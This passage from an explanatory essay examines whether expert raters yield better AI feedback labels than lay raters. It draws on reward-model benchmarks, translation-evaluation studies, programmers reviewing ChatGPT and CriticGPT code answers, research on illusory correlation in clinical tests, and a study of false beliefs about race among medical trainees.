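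Jha's second dataset is MT-Bench, a benchmark of AI conversations in which the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same answers. The two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the comparisons where each group was unanimous. These qualified groups differed about as often as the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref, which is another reason for caution.

None of these figures shows who was right, because Jha had no independent record of the correct answers. Experts rejecting a common falsehood that crowdworkers accepted would count as a difference between the groups, but so would a disagreement about tone.

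Jha also asked three AI models to judge a sample of the MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because developers had trained the models on crowdworkers' preferences, though Jha did not test this. If that is the reason, a developer who replaces crowdworkers with AI judges may keep some of the crowdworkers' rating habits.

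### Reward models trained on specialists' labels

Better labels matter for training only if they produce a better reward model. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that measure whether a reward model scores correct answers higher than incorrect ones. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the incorrect answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the correct one.

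Wang and colleagues trained the same language model on several datasets. It scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench when trained on all the English comparisons from HelpSteer3-Preference, and 77.3% and 68.6% when trained on the older HelpSteer2-Preference. The newer dataset included judgments from scientists and programmers, but it was also more than three times as large and came from different prompts, so the specialists may account for only part of the improvement.

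Training on one portion of HelpSteer3-Preference at a time gives a closer look at the raters' qualifications.

| Portion used for training | What its raters needed | Comparisons | RM-Bench | Hard part of RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No subject qualification | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | A relevant degree | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
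| Code | Work as a software engineer | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | 8,063 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |

The raters with science and mathematics degrees produced about the same results as the general raters with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. Each of their labels may have been more informative, or their prompts may have been more useful for training. Their labels did not make the reward model more accurate about facts, at least on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, where it scored 63.0% with the specialists' labels and 63.6% with the general raters'.

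The best RM-Bench score came from raters who had to be fluent in a language but didn't need a degree in the subject, and the lowest came from the software engineers. Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions may explain the engineers' result, because they asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks' coding questions test only correctness. An expert following such instructions may reasonably prefer a well-presented program even if it has a bug.

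The reward model trained on all the English data was also still biased toward longer answers. It preferred a short correct answer to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. For the multilingual model, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The raters, prompts and annotation companies all differed between the two datasets, so the comparison doesn't show why the multilingual model was less biased.

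Wang and colleagues also used the English reward model to train a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Training with an older reward model raised it to only 80.7. This is evidence of better behaviour overall, but the test was not designed to count misconceptions.

### Gains from better procedures

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence about care, because they changed the procedure but kept the same annotators. Fewer than 20 trained people, including some of the researchers, labelled the data. Liu and colleagues did not hire them as specialists in the subjects they judged, and note that people without domain expertise could not easily settle some comparisons.

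The annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

- When annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points.
- When they also received notes on the task and guidelines for judging that particular comparison, it rose by 1.1 points.
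- When they followed the full procedure, which added search engines and AI assistants, it rose by 3.2 points.

The researchers had checked beforehand that the three sets produced similar reward models, with a difference of at most 0.6 points, so the choice of data could explain the 0.4-point gain but not the 3.2-point gain. Ordinary annotators who have good instructions and look things up may provide much of the benefit that developers hope to get from annotators with credentials. However, looking things up doesn't help when the sources repeat the misconception.

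In a related test, filtering the data with human annotation improved the reward model by 2.3 points, while filtering it with language models alone improved it by only 0.1.

One of the finished reward models scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench, well above the best results from Wang and colleagues' standard reward models, which were much larger. It was trained on 26 million comparisons, most of which AI models had curated with guidance from the human labels. A reward model can evidently score high on these benchmarks without specialist raters, but they might have improved this one too.

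Specialists may become more valuable as reward models improve. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a 2025 paper, notes that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further. Crowdworkers' factual judgments can do little to improve a reward model that is already more accurate than they are on a subject.

No published study appears to have run the most direct test, which would be to train one reward model on lay labels and another on expert labels for the same prompts and answers. MultiPref would make this possible, since it has two labels of each kind for every comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, but only to test whether information about preference strength improves them. Jha expects differences between the groups to affect reward models, but tested only AI judges.

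A useful version of the experiment would test both reward models on questions about common misconceptions, using correct answers that researchers had established independently of both groups. It would also need a third set of labels from lay people with plenty of time and good search tools. If a reward model trained on those labels did as well as the one trained on the experts' labels, the developer would not have needed to pay for credentials.

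## Translators and programmers judging work in their own trade

The graduates in Wu and Aji's experiment could have a degree in any subject. Professional translators and programmers are a better test of domain expertise, because researchers have asked both to judge machine output in their own field. Translators overturned the verdict of less qualified raters. Programmers generally preferred good answers but missed many errors, even when they were paid reviewers with plenty of time.

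Translation ratings are closely related to AI feedback. Developers use them to train automatic metrics that score new translations, and *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* describes how researchers have tried using these metrics as reward models.

### Marking each error in a translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which people rate competing translation systems. In 2020, its raters scored each segment of text from 0 to 100. For Chinese to English, crowdworkers compared the machine's English with a human translation, so they did not need to read Chinese. For English to German, a mix of researchers and translators compared the machine's German with the English original.

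Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, asked professional translators to rate ten of the translations in each language pair again, including some by people. The translators used a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlighted each error, chose a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and marked it as major or minor. The score for a segment is the sum of the weights:

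MQM score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors

A lower score is better. Minor punctuation errors count 0.1, and a segment too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors scores 25. A segment with one mistranslated name, one awkward phrase and one misplaced quotation mark would score 6.1. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma", counts as a major error.

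The weights are partly a matter of judgment. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the systems well while keeping their ranking stable.

The new ratings changed the ranking considerably. WMT's crowdworkers had rated only one human translation from Chinese to English, and they ranked it last out of nine. The professionals ranked it second, behind another human translation and ahead of every machine system. One machine system, DiDi, fell from second place to ninth. For English to German, WMT's raters had ranked the three human translations first, fourth and tenth, whereas the professionals ranked them first, second and third.

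### Did the raters or the marking scheme make the difference?

MQM raters look for specific errors, so the scheme could have changed the ranking. To separate the effect of the scheme from that of expertise, Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers and a different group of professionals rate the translations on the same simple scale from 0 to 6, with access to the whole document. The table shows some of the English-to-German results.

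| Translation | WMT's original rank | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Online-A (machine) | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowdworkers scored the best human translation only 0.20 points above the best machine translation, while the professionals' gap was 1.21 points. On this simple scale, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs, as they did with MQM. Most of the change in ranking therefore came from the raters. The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowdworkers gave one, but averaging over 1,418 segments would already have removed most of the random error.

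A preference for literal translations may be one source of shared error. Linguists had produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could, which made it harder to match word by word with the original. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers favour literal translations that are easy to check. If so, closeness to the original wording is a surface cue like length or confidence. However, WMT's own raters, some of whom were translators, had placed the paraphrase last. A translation background may therefore not stop raters from relying on this cue when they only have to give a quick overall score.

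MQM made more difference to individual segments. The professionals' simple scores and their MQM scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 across segments, where 1 would mean the same order. Mistakes about individual segments can cancel out when researchers rank whole systems. A false belief about one subject affects only a few answers, so raters who hold it can rank systems well overall and still mislabel those answers.

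Raters' judgments also depend on whether they can see the surrounding document. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) treats context and the choice of raters as separate influences, because raters can catch some errors only by reading several sentences together, such as a pronoun that fits its own sentence but refers to the wrong person. All the groups in Freitag and colleagues' study could see the document, so context cannot explain why they disagreed.

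These translations had no answer key. Freitag and colleagues used the professionals' MQM scores as their standard, so a misconception common among translators would have counted as correct.

### How close trained non-professionals come

WMT later moved from crowdworkers towards professional translators, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025). But raters trained in MQM are expensive and, for some languages, hard to find. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme in which raters highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, without choosing a category. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their highlights in view. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) uses data from WMT's 2025 evaluation, which applied this scheme to 14 language pairs.

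Kocmi and colleagues compared two groups of raters on output from 13 English-to-German translation systems. Bilingual speakers and translators without training in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) took a median of 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 seconds for professionals using MQM. Both groups agreed with an earlier, more thorough MQM evaluation about which system was better in 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs, so MQM training added little for ranking systems.

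Finding individual errors is harder. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups on eight English-to-Russian translations. WMT's raters and a group of in-house evaluators both used error span annotation. The in-house evaluators were native Russian speakers with advanced English but did not need a translation background. The third group, professional translators, used a more detailed scheme with five severity levels.

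WMT's raters spent about 34 seconds on each segment and marked 0.65 errors. The evaluators spent 2.5 minutes and marked 3.34, and the professionals spent 6.3 minutes and marked 4.66. WMT's raters and the evaluators used the same scheme, so the fivefold difference between them came mostly from the people and the time they spent. The evaluators marked almost as many major errors per segment as the professionals (1.68 compared with 1.74), but they were often different errors. Across all severities, the evaluators marked only 52% of the errors the professionals found.

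The same professionals rated two machine systems as more accurate than the human translation but less fluent. This is some evidence that translators do not simply favour their own profession's work. The ratings also supersede Freitag and colleagues' conclusion that machine translation was still far from human quality.

The later study *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 600 English-to-Russian translations from 35 professional translators and 82 trained assessors, who again had advanced English but no formal translation training. Both groups received the same training materials and marking scheme. The researchers took two professionals' marks as the standard and compared everyone else's with them, including a third professional's.

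| Raters | Median time per segment | Major errors found | Agreement on which translation was better | Cost of 10,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 14 minutes | 65% | 75% | $48,920 |
| Trained assessors | 5 minutes | 56% | 68% | $6,500 |
| WMT's raters | About 68 seconds | 27% | 43% | Not given |
| Three AI models combined | Not given | 82% | 69% | $1,720 |

The assessors closed about three-quarters of the gap between WMT's raters and the professionals in finding major errors, at less than a seventh of the professionals' cost. They found 50% of the major errors when they saw one translation at a time instead of two side by side. The professionals spent nearly three times as long on each segment, which probably explains part of their remaining lead.

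The combined AI models found more of the major errors than the third professional did. They were also more precise, as about 71% of the errors they called major matched a major error in the standard, compared with 65% for the professional. Developers could therefore use AI models instead of crowdworkers or translators, at least for this language pair. But the standard still consists of translators' opinions, so the table cannot show whether people or models would catch an error that translators share.

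*Beyond Prompts* also tests, on a small scale, how poor labels affect a model. The researchers gave an AI evaluator a few marked translations as examples in its prompt. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false ones fell from 39.3 out of 100 with no examples to 37.0 with examples from WMT's raters. Examples marked by a single professional made little difference, while examples that several professionals had discussed and agreed on improved the score. The researchers did not train a model on any of these labels, but the result shows that raters' omissions can carry over into a model's judgments.

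### What translators miss when they hurry

These comparisons still don't separate the effect of skill from the effect of time. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, came closer by having professional translators at Google review their own annotations. The translators deleted about a tenth of their original error marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. They presumably knew no more about either language the second time, so they had overlooked these errors through lack of time or attention.

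Kocmi and colleagues found an even larger difference between two groups of professionals who used MQM on the same translations. Their own group marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the group from the earlier evaluation marked 3.37. The two groups used different software, but Kocmi and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the raters. When the same MQM professionals repeated the task two months later, they marked an overlapping error only about 29% of the time.

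Kocmi and colleagues also replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing phrases such as "squirrels tense" in a sentence about a meeting. The MQM professionals marked only 76% of these insertions, even though noticing them takes no training in translation. A developer who pays for translators but allows them less than a minute per segment will lose some of the benefit of their training.

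Other errors do take knowledge to spot. In one of Kocmi and colleagues' examples, a machine translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data into a computer. A careful reader with weak German could check the sentence at length and still miss the problem. Translators should be able to remove this kind of error from feedback data because they have the knowledge that lay raters lack.

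### Programmers and ChatGPT's wrong answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested whether programmers notice when a well-written technical answer is wrong. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers agreed on a method, divided most of the answers between them and checked them against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. The model is now old, but the way people responded to its mistakes is still informative.

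Twelve people with programming experience then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, without being told which was which. Eleven were students and one was a professional software engineer. They had three to eight years of experience, and most described themselves as proficient. They could run code and search the internet, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

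The participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers as more correct, with an average of 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's. Their knowledge clearly helped, but they failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and in 77% of those cases it was wrong.

That 77% partly reflects the researchers' choice of questions, since ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. If the participants saw all eight equally often, someone who picked ChatGPT's answers at random would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. With only 56 comparisons in total, the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that when participants chose ChatGPT's answers, correctness was not the reason.

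Seven of the twelve participants said in interviews that clear explanations and thorough, readable solutions had led them to believe wrong answers. Some liked ChatGPT's polite, structured style, and one said of an answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". These cues resemble the length and confidence that swayed less qualified raters.

Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise for missing errors. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it, but their study had twelve participants, who rated their own familiarity, so it could have detected only a very strong link.

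The conditions also made careful checking difficult. Each person got through about five questions in 20 minutes, or roughly two minutes per answer. They all tested some code but often missed errors that would have taken a long read of the documentation to find. In the survey, they gave overall ratings of correctness and usefulness and did not have to identify particular mistakes.

### Paid code reviewers with more time

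At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) removed most of these limits in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They recruited reviewers from the contractors who rated answers for training ChatGPT. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the test. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes per task. They also had to write comments describing what was wrong.

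To know what the reviewers should find, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor wrote down what the bug was, and other contractors later judged whether a review had caught it. This gave the researchers a standard that did not depend on most reviewers agreeing.

ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model the researchers had trained to criticise code, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on similar bugs, but ChatGPT did not. The researchers had asked the contractors to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts, which should have made the test harder for models.

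McAleese and colleagues say the most important reason for the poor results was that reviewers made fewer comments than the models. They also cite reviewers' occasional lack of knowledge of the software library involved and the difficulty of finding some bugs. Extra time solves the first problem only if reviewers keep looking after they find something to report.

Expertise can be narrow even within one trade. A programmer with five years of Python experience may never have used the library in the code they are rating, and on questions about that library they are close to a lay rater.

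The reviewers did better than the models in one respect, reporting far fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT produced by itself.

McAleese and colleagues also examined real ChatGPT training data, including many non-coding tasks. They asked CriticGPT to criticise answers that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without AI criticism, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that the model had criticised, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the agreement between first and second raters would have made the labels look more reliable than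 they were.

This evidence concerns labels that developers had collected for training. McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on corrected labels, so they could only assume that catching more errors would improve a model's behaviour.

### Why the two trades differed

Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. Freitag and colleagues averaged ratings over many segments, which hides individual oversights, while the programming studies counted each missed error. Translators also miss many errors by that stricter measure. In *Beyond Prompts*, a professional did not mark about a third of the major errors that a colleague had marked.

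The trades also differ in where the evidence lies. A translator can usually judge a translation by reading it alongside the original. A programmer may need to know how code behaves when it runs, or how a library behaves under unusual conditions. Tools help with some of this, but running code doesn't show whether it solves the right problem. In Kabir and colleagues' sample, 54% of the incorrect ChatGPT answers contained conceptual errors, which were typically misinterpretations of the question.

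Making raters point to specific errors encourages them to look more closely, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack. The code reviewers had to describe each bug and still missed many. Raters also won't highlight a false statement that they believe, even when asked to mark errors.

A list of possible errors from another person or an AI model can draw raters' attention to errors, but it can also mislead them. Riley and colleagues added false error marks to some translations before professionals reviewed them. The professionals left an average of 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German, and one rater left 79%. McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels. If every rater starts from the same model's list, they could all repeat the model's mistakes.

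## Clinicians and students who saw the same false signs in psychological tests

In the 1960s, the American psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman found that clinicians widely agreed on what certain test results meant, although research had failed to support those interpretations, and that untrained students made the same mistakes. These mistakes came from shared beliefs, whereas many of the mistakes translators and programmers make when judging work in their own trade are oversights. The research didn't involve rating AI answers or training a model, so it is evidence only about what people believe and how they come to believe it.

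### Signs in patients' drawings

In the Draw-a-Person test, a clinician asks a patient to draw a person and looks for signs of the patient's personality and problems in the drawing. *Test results are what you think they are* (Chapman and Chapman, 1982) cites a survey that found the test was one of the two most widely used psychological tests.

For their 1967 study, the Chapmans asked clinical psychologists which features of the drawings went with particular symptoms and traits. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld report in their encyclopedia entry *Illusory Correlation* that 91% of the clinicians took unusual eyes as a sign of suspiciousness and 82% took a large or emphasised head as a sign of intelligence. Many earlier studies had contradicted these beliefs.

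The figure for eyes is close to the one in the first section's invented example, where 90% of experts preferred a false answer and their votes gave it a large advantage.

The belief about heads is less clearly wrong than the one about eyes. In their 2000 review, *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb accepted that some features of human figure drawings may be moderately valid signs of intelligence, but considered such features largely or entirely invalid as signs of mental illness.

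The Chapmans then showed 45 drawings to 108 introductory psychology students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. They paired statements with drawings so that no symptom went with any particular feature. When asked afterwards what people with each symptom tended to draw, the students reported the same links as the clinicians, including unusual eyes for suspiciousness and broad shoulders for worries about manliness.

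*Annotated Bibliography* (2003), Bowling Green State University's guide to this research, summarises five further experiments in which the Chapmans tried to weaken the effect or find its source.

| What the Chapmans changed | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the drawings on three successive days | 56 | The false links did not weaken |
| Students heard the test explained but saw no drawings | 44 | They named the same links |
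| Symptoms appeared less often with the expected feature | 38 | The false links weakened but survived |
| Students had more time and could win $20 for accuracy | 41 | The false links survived |
| Students could also sort the cards and take notes | 42 | The false links survived |

The students who saw no drawings had no evidence to misread, so they must have already held the idea. Time and money did not remove the error, although both are sensible remedies when raters miss mistakes because they rush.

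The clinicians in the 1967 study answered a survey about their professional experience and never did the students' task, so the study doesn't show how they would have read the same cards. Nor does it show where their beliefs came from. Watts and colleagues note that the manuals for the test listed the same signs, so the clinicians may have gotten them from books, their own intuition, or both. The students' answers show that people can form these beliefs without training, but not how much training adds to them.

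### How unrelated things come to look related

The Chapmans called the students' mistake illusory correlation, which means seeing a link between two kinds of event that are unrelated, less strongly linked than they seem, or linked in the opposite direction. The invented figures below show how a clinician who has tested 100 patients could make this mistake.

| | Suspicious patient | Patient not suspicious |
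|---|---|---|
| Drew unusual eyes | 12 | 18 |
| Drew ordinary eyes | 28 | 42 |

Of the 30 patients who drew unusual eyes, 12 (40%) were suspicious. Of the 70 who drew ordinary eyes, 28 (also 40%) were suspicious, so a clinician cannot use the eyes to identify which patients are suspicious.

But the 12 suspicious patients who drew unusual eyes are easy to remember. Watts and colleagues explain that people give too much weight to cases in which both things occur, because these are memorable and fit what people expect, while things that did not happen are hard to remember. Suppose the clinician remembers all 12 of these patients but only half of the patients in each of the other cells. The remembered figures are then 12 and 9 in the top row and 14 and 21 in the bottom row. Among the patients the clinician remembers, 57% of those who drew unusual eyes were suspicious, compared with 40% of the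 others.

A clinician who reasoned perfectly from these memories would still reach the wrong conclusion. After seeing 1,000 patients instead of 100, the clinician would have the same two percentages and more confidence in them. In an experiment that BGSU summarises, Lueger and Petzel (1979) gave four groups of students 3, 18, 45 or 65 of the drawings, and the illusory correlation grew with the number of drawings.

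The Chapmans thought that associations between ideas determined which false links people saw. For example, people associate suspiciousness with watching others closely, and intelligence with the head. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) describes several ways such an association could distort judgment. It may determine which links people think of checking, lead them to interpret an ambiguous drawing as they expect, and make confirming cases easier to recall.

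King and Koehler tested the idea on graphology, the practice of reading personality from handwriting. They randomly paired 40 handwriting samples with invented personality profiles and showed them to people unfamiliar with graphology. The participants reported links that graphologists also claim, such as one between large handwriting and egotism. Similarity in meaning between the words for the handwriting and the words for the trait helped predict their judgments, but the statistics of the 40 cases did not.

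In earlier research that King and Koehler review, trained graphologists' interpretations of handwriting had an average correlation of 0.42 with one another, compared with 0.30 for lay people's. Yet a review of 17 studies found that graphologists were no better than other people at predicting job performance. A developer who chose raters by their inter-rater reliability would prefer the graphologists, even though their predictions would be no more accurate.

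Not everyone sees an illusory correlation. BGSU lists five experiments in which researchers asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether the materials contained a link that was not there. The share who reported the link ranged from 20% to 55%, and was above 40% in four of the five experiments. Most of these shares are close to one half, the point at which a majority vote stops reducing error.

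### False signs that hid better ones

In 1969, the Chapmans repeated their work using the Rorschach test, in which patients say what inkblots look like to them. They studied supposed signs of male homosexuality, which American psychiatry's diagnostic manual then classed as a disorder. They asked 32 practising clinicians what they had noticed in patients' responses. The clinicians reported signs that seemed intuitive but that research did not support, such as seeing feminine clothing in a blot. They failed to report less intuitive signs that research did support.

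Students again reported the clinicians' false signs when the materials contained no relationship. The Chapmans then changed the materials so that the supported signs went with homosexuality, but students still reported the false signs. They noticed the real relationship only when the Chapmans removed the false signs from the cards.

This suggests that a misconception can also keep raters from noticing a less obvious feature that would help them, because they think they already know what distinguishes a good answer.

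The Rorschach remained popular long after these results. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a 1995 survey in which 43% of clinical psychologists said they used it "frequently" or "always". Their own review found support for a few of its measures and none for the substantial majority. Clinicians who use the test are therefore right about some of what they see in it, which probably makes their errors harder for them to identify.

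### Students who had taken a course on the test

Dowling and Graham (1976) came closer to testing what training does by giving the same task to people with different amounts of training. They used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire scored on ten scales, such as Depression. Their participants were 28 undergraduates and 26 graduate students in clinical psychology who had completed a course on the test.

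Each participant studied 100 items, each of which paired the name of one scale with two of ten descriptions of behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible". The researchers made the pairings at random. Participants then said which scales had appeared most often with each description. The undergraduates as a group saw false links for six of the ten descriptions, and the graduate students for nine.

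Watts and colleagues report that the researchers chose descriptions that had no stronger statistical link to one scale than to another, so that the graduate students' answers would not reflect something true about real patients. The graduate students knew more about what the scale names meant, which may have given them more associations to mislead them.

The result fits the idea that training strengthened the error, but it is not strong evidence for it. Dowling and Graham could not randomly assign people to the course, and students who choose clinical psychology may already differ from other students. With only ten descriptions, the gap between six and nine could also be chance. It is safer to conclude that the course did not protect the students from illusory correlation.

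Starr and Katkin (1969) found much the same with a test in which patients complete unfinished sentences. They showed undergraduates, clinical psychology graduate students and other psychology graduate students every pairing of five problems with five completed sentences. The participants strongly tended to see the links that clinicians believed in, and very few noticed that each sentence appeared equally often with each problem.

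Some evidence suggests that advanced students are less likely to see false signs. In a 1981 dissertation that BGSU summarises, Robertson showed students materials in which signs and symptoms were unrelated. In one experiment, 41% of introductory students said there was a relationship, compared with 20% of advanced undergraduates and graduate students in psychology in another. The experiments had different purposes, so their results are only loosely comparable. But advanced students have usually studied statistics, and learning how to test for a relationship may protect people from this error in a way that learning what a test supposedly means does not.

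Warning people seems to do little. Kurtz and Garfield (1978) gave some of their students instructions intended to prevent the error in the Rorschach task, but these had no effect. A line in an annotation guide telling raters to beware of false associations would probably fail too.

### Does experience make clinicians more accurate?

The Chapmans deliberately studied signs that did not work, but Lewis Goldberg had earlier compared professionals and lay people on a test that did contain some useful information. In the Bender-Gestalt test, patients copy geometric figures, and clinicians have used the copies to look for brain damage. In 1959, Goldberg gave the same set of copies to psychologists, psychology trainees and hospital secretaries, and asked them which patients had brain damage. The psychologists did no better than the secretaries, and all three groups were right about two-thirds of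 the time, compared with half for guessing.

That study was small and covered only one test. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) pooled research from 1970 to 1996 on whether clinicians with more education or experience make more accurate judgments. The paper notes that clinicians believe experience improves their accuracy, while researchers had generally concluded that it does not.

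In the pooled result, more experienced clinicians were slightly more accurate than less experienced ones, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (d = 0.12). If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a more experienced clinician would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 53% of the time. An update covering 6,685 clinicians in research from 1997 to 2010 found d = 0.16, which barely changes this figure.

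These averages are less useful for deciding whether to hire experts than they seem, because many of the comparisons were between people who already had some training, and a developer usually wants to know whether a clinician would do better than someone with none. One of the largest effects in Spengler and colleagues' analysis came from a 1988 study by Lambert and Wertheimer that made nearly this comparison, between people with no clinical experience and people with a good deal of it. The effect was d = 1.71, which means an experienced person would be more accurate than an inexperienced one about 89% of the time. The biggest gains may therefore come early. If so, a developer has good reason to prefer a trained clinician to a crowdworker, but little reason to pay extra for twenty years of practice instead of five.

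A developer also cannot easily identify the accurate clinicians by asking how confident they are. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found only a small relationship between their confidence and their accuracy.

### When intuition deserves trust

Some professionals do develop reliable intuition. The psychologist Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying such people, including firefighters who made good decisions under pressure, while Daniel Kahneman was best known for research on errors in intuitive judgment. In 2009, the two published a joint paper on when professionals' intuition is reliable.

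They agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain valid cues, meaning signs that predict what the expert is trying to judge. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence does not show whether either condition holds.

The Chapmans' results may not apply to experts in general, because a Draw-a-Person test offers few valid cues about mental illness. Even a gifted clinician had little to learn from it. A pharmacist checking a dose is in a much better position, because the safe range is well established and can be looked up.

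The conditions also help explain why feedback works in some experiments and fails in others. Feedback seems to have helped only when there was a real pattern for people to find. The people who estimated numbers of asterisks for Fiechter and Kornell had a valid cue, since the asterisks were in front of them, and they lost most of their shared bias after twelve rounds of feedback. Waller and Keeley (1978) tried explanations and feedback on illusory correlations. According to BGSU, neither made any difference when the sign and the symptom were unrelated, but the illusion shrank when the real relationship was the opposite of the expected one.

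Even intensive training may not be enough to correct illusory correlation. Golding and Rorer (1972) trained 120 students with feedback on Rorschach materials and concluded that the illusory correlation resisted change.

### Raters who never learn which answer was right

Whether a person who rates AI answers has valid cues depends on the question. A programmer can see that a function returns the wrong value. Someone judging which of two replies would help a distressed user more has much less evidence, and psychiatrists who rate chatbots often disagree with one another.

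Annotation almost never meets the feedback condition. A doctor compares two answers about chest pain, clicks on one and moves to the next pair, usually with no patient whose outcome could show that the choice was bad. After 5,000 comparisons, the doctor will be faster and know the interface better, but will have had little opportunity to discover a mistaken medical belief.

Raters may also be told whether they agree with their colleagues, which can correct carelessness. But among the clinicians the Chapmans surveyed, someone who doubted the sign about eyes would have disagreed with nine out of ten colleagues. A developer who warned or dismissed raters for disagreeing would have taught that person to give the wrong answer.

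Raters must therefore rely mostly on accuracy they gained in previous work, where the quality of feedback varies a great deal, even within one profession. A surgeon usually finds out within days whether a wound has become infected. A clinician who decides from a drawing that a patient is suspicious may never see an independent measure of suspiciousness, and may read the patient's later silence as confirmation. Both have a licence and years of experience, so a developer who looks only at credentials cannot tell which of them had better feedback. Developers would learn more by asking, for each kind of question, how members of the profession find out that they were wrong.

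A developer could also supply some of the missing feedback by mixing in cases with known outcomes and telling raters the result soon after they answer. The feedback would need to be based on what actually happened. If it were based on senior colleagues' opinions, raters could learn the profession's own errors, such as the false beliefs about race that some medical trainees hold.

How raters see these results probably matters too. In an early experiment that BGSU describes, Ward and Jenkins (1965) asked people to judge whether two things were related. People who saw only a summary table were reasonably accurate, but those who saw the cases one at a time did worse, even when they received the same summary afterwards. A developer with outcome records should therefore give raters the totals from all four cells before a few striking cases shape their opinion.

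## False beliefs about race in medical training and in language models

The Chapmans studied clinicians and untrained students but gave the two groups different tasks. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) asked lay people and medical trainees to judge the same false statements about how Black and white bodies differ. The trainees accepted fewer of the statements than the lay people did, but about half of the trainees still accepted at least one.

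### Eleven false statements

Participants rated 15 statements on a six-point scale from "definitely untrue" to "definitely true". Eleven were false. The other four described differences that the researchers considered real, such as rates of heart disease, though they noted that the evidence for one, bone density, was mixed.

The lay participants were 92 white Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The trainees were 222 white medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). About 73% of the lay people and 50% of the trainees rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. On average, lay people accepted 22.4% of the false statements and trainees accepted 11.6%.

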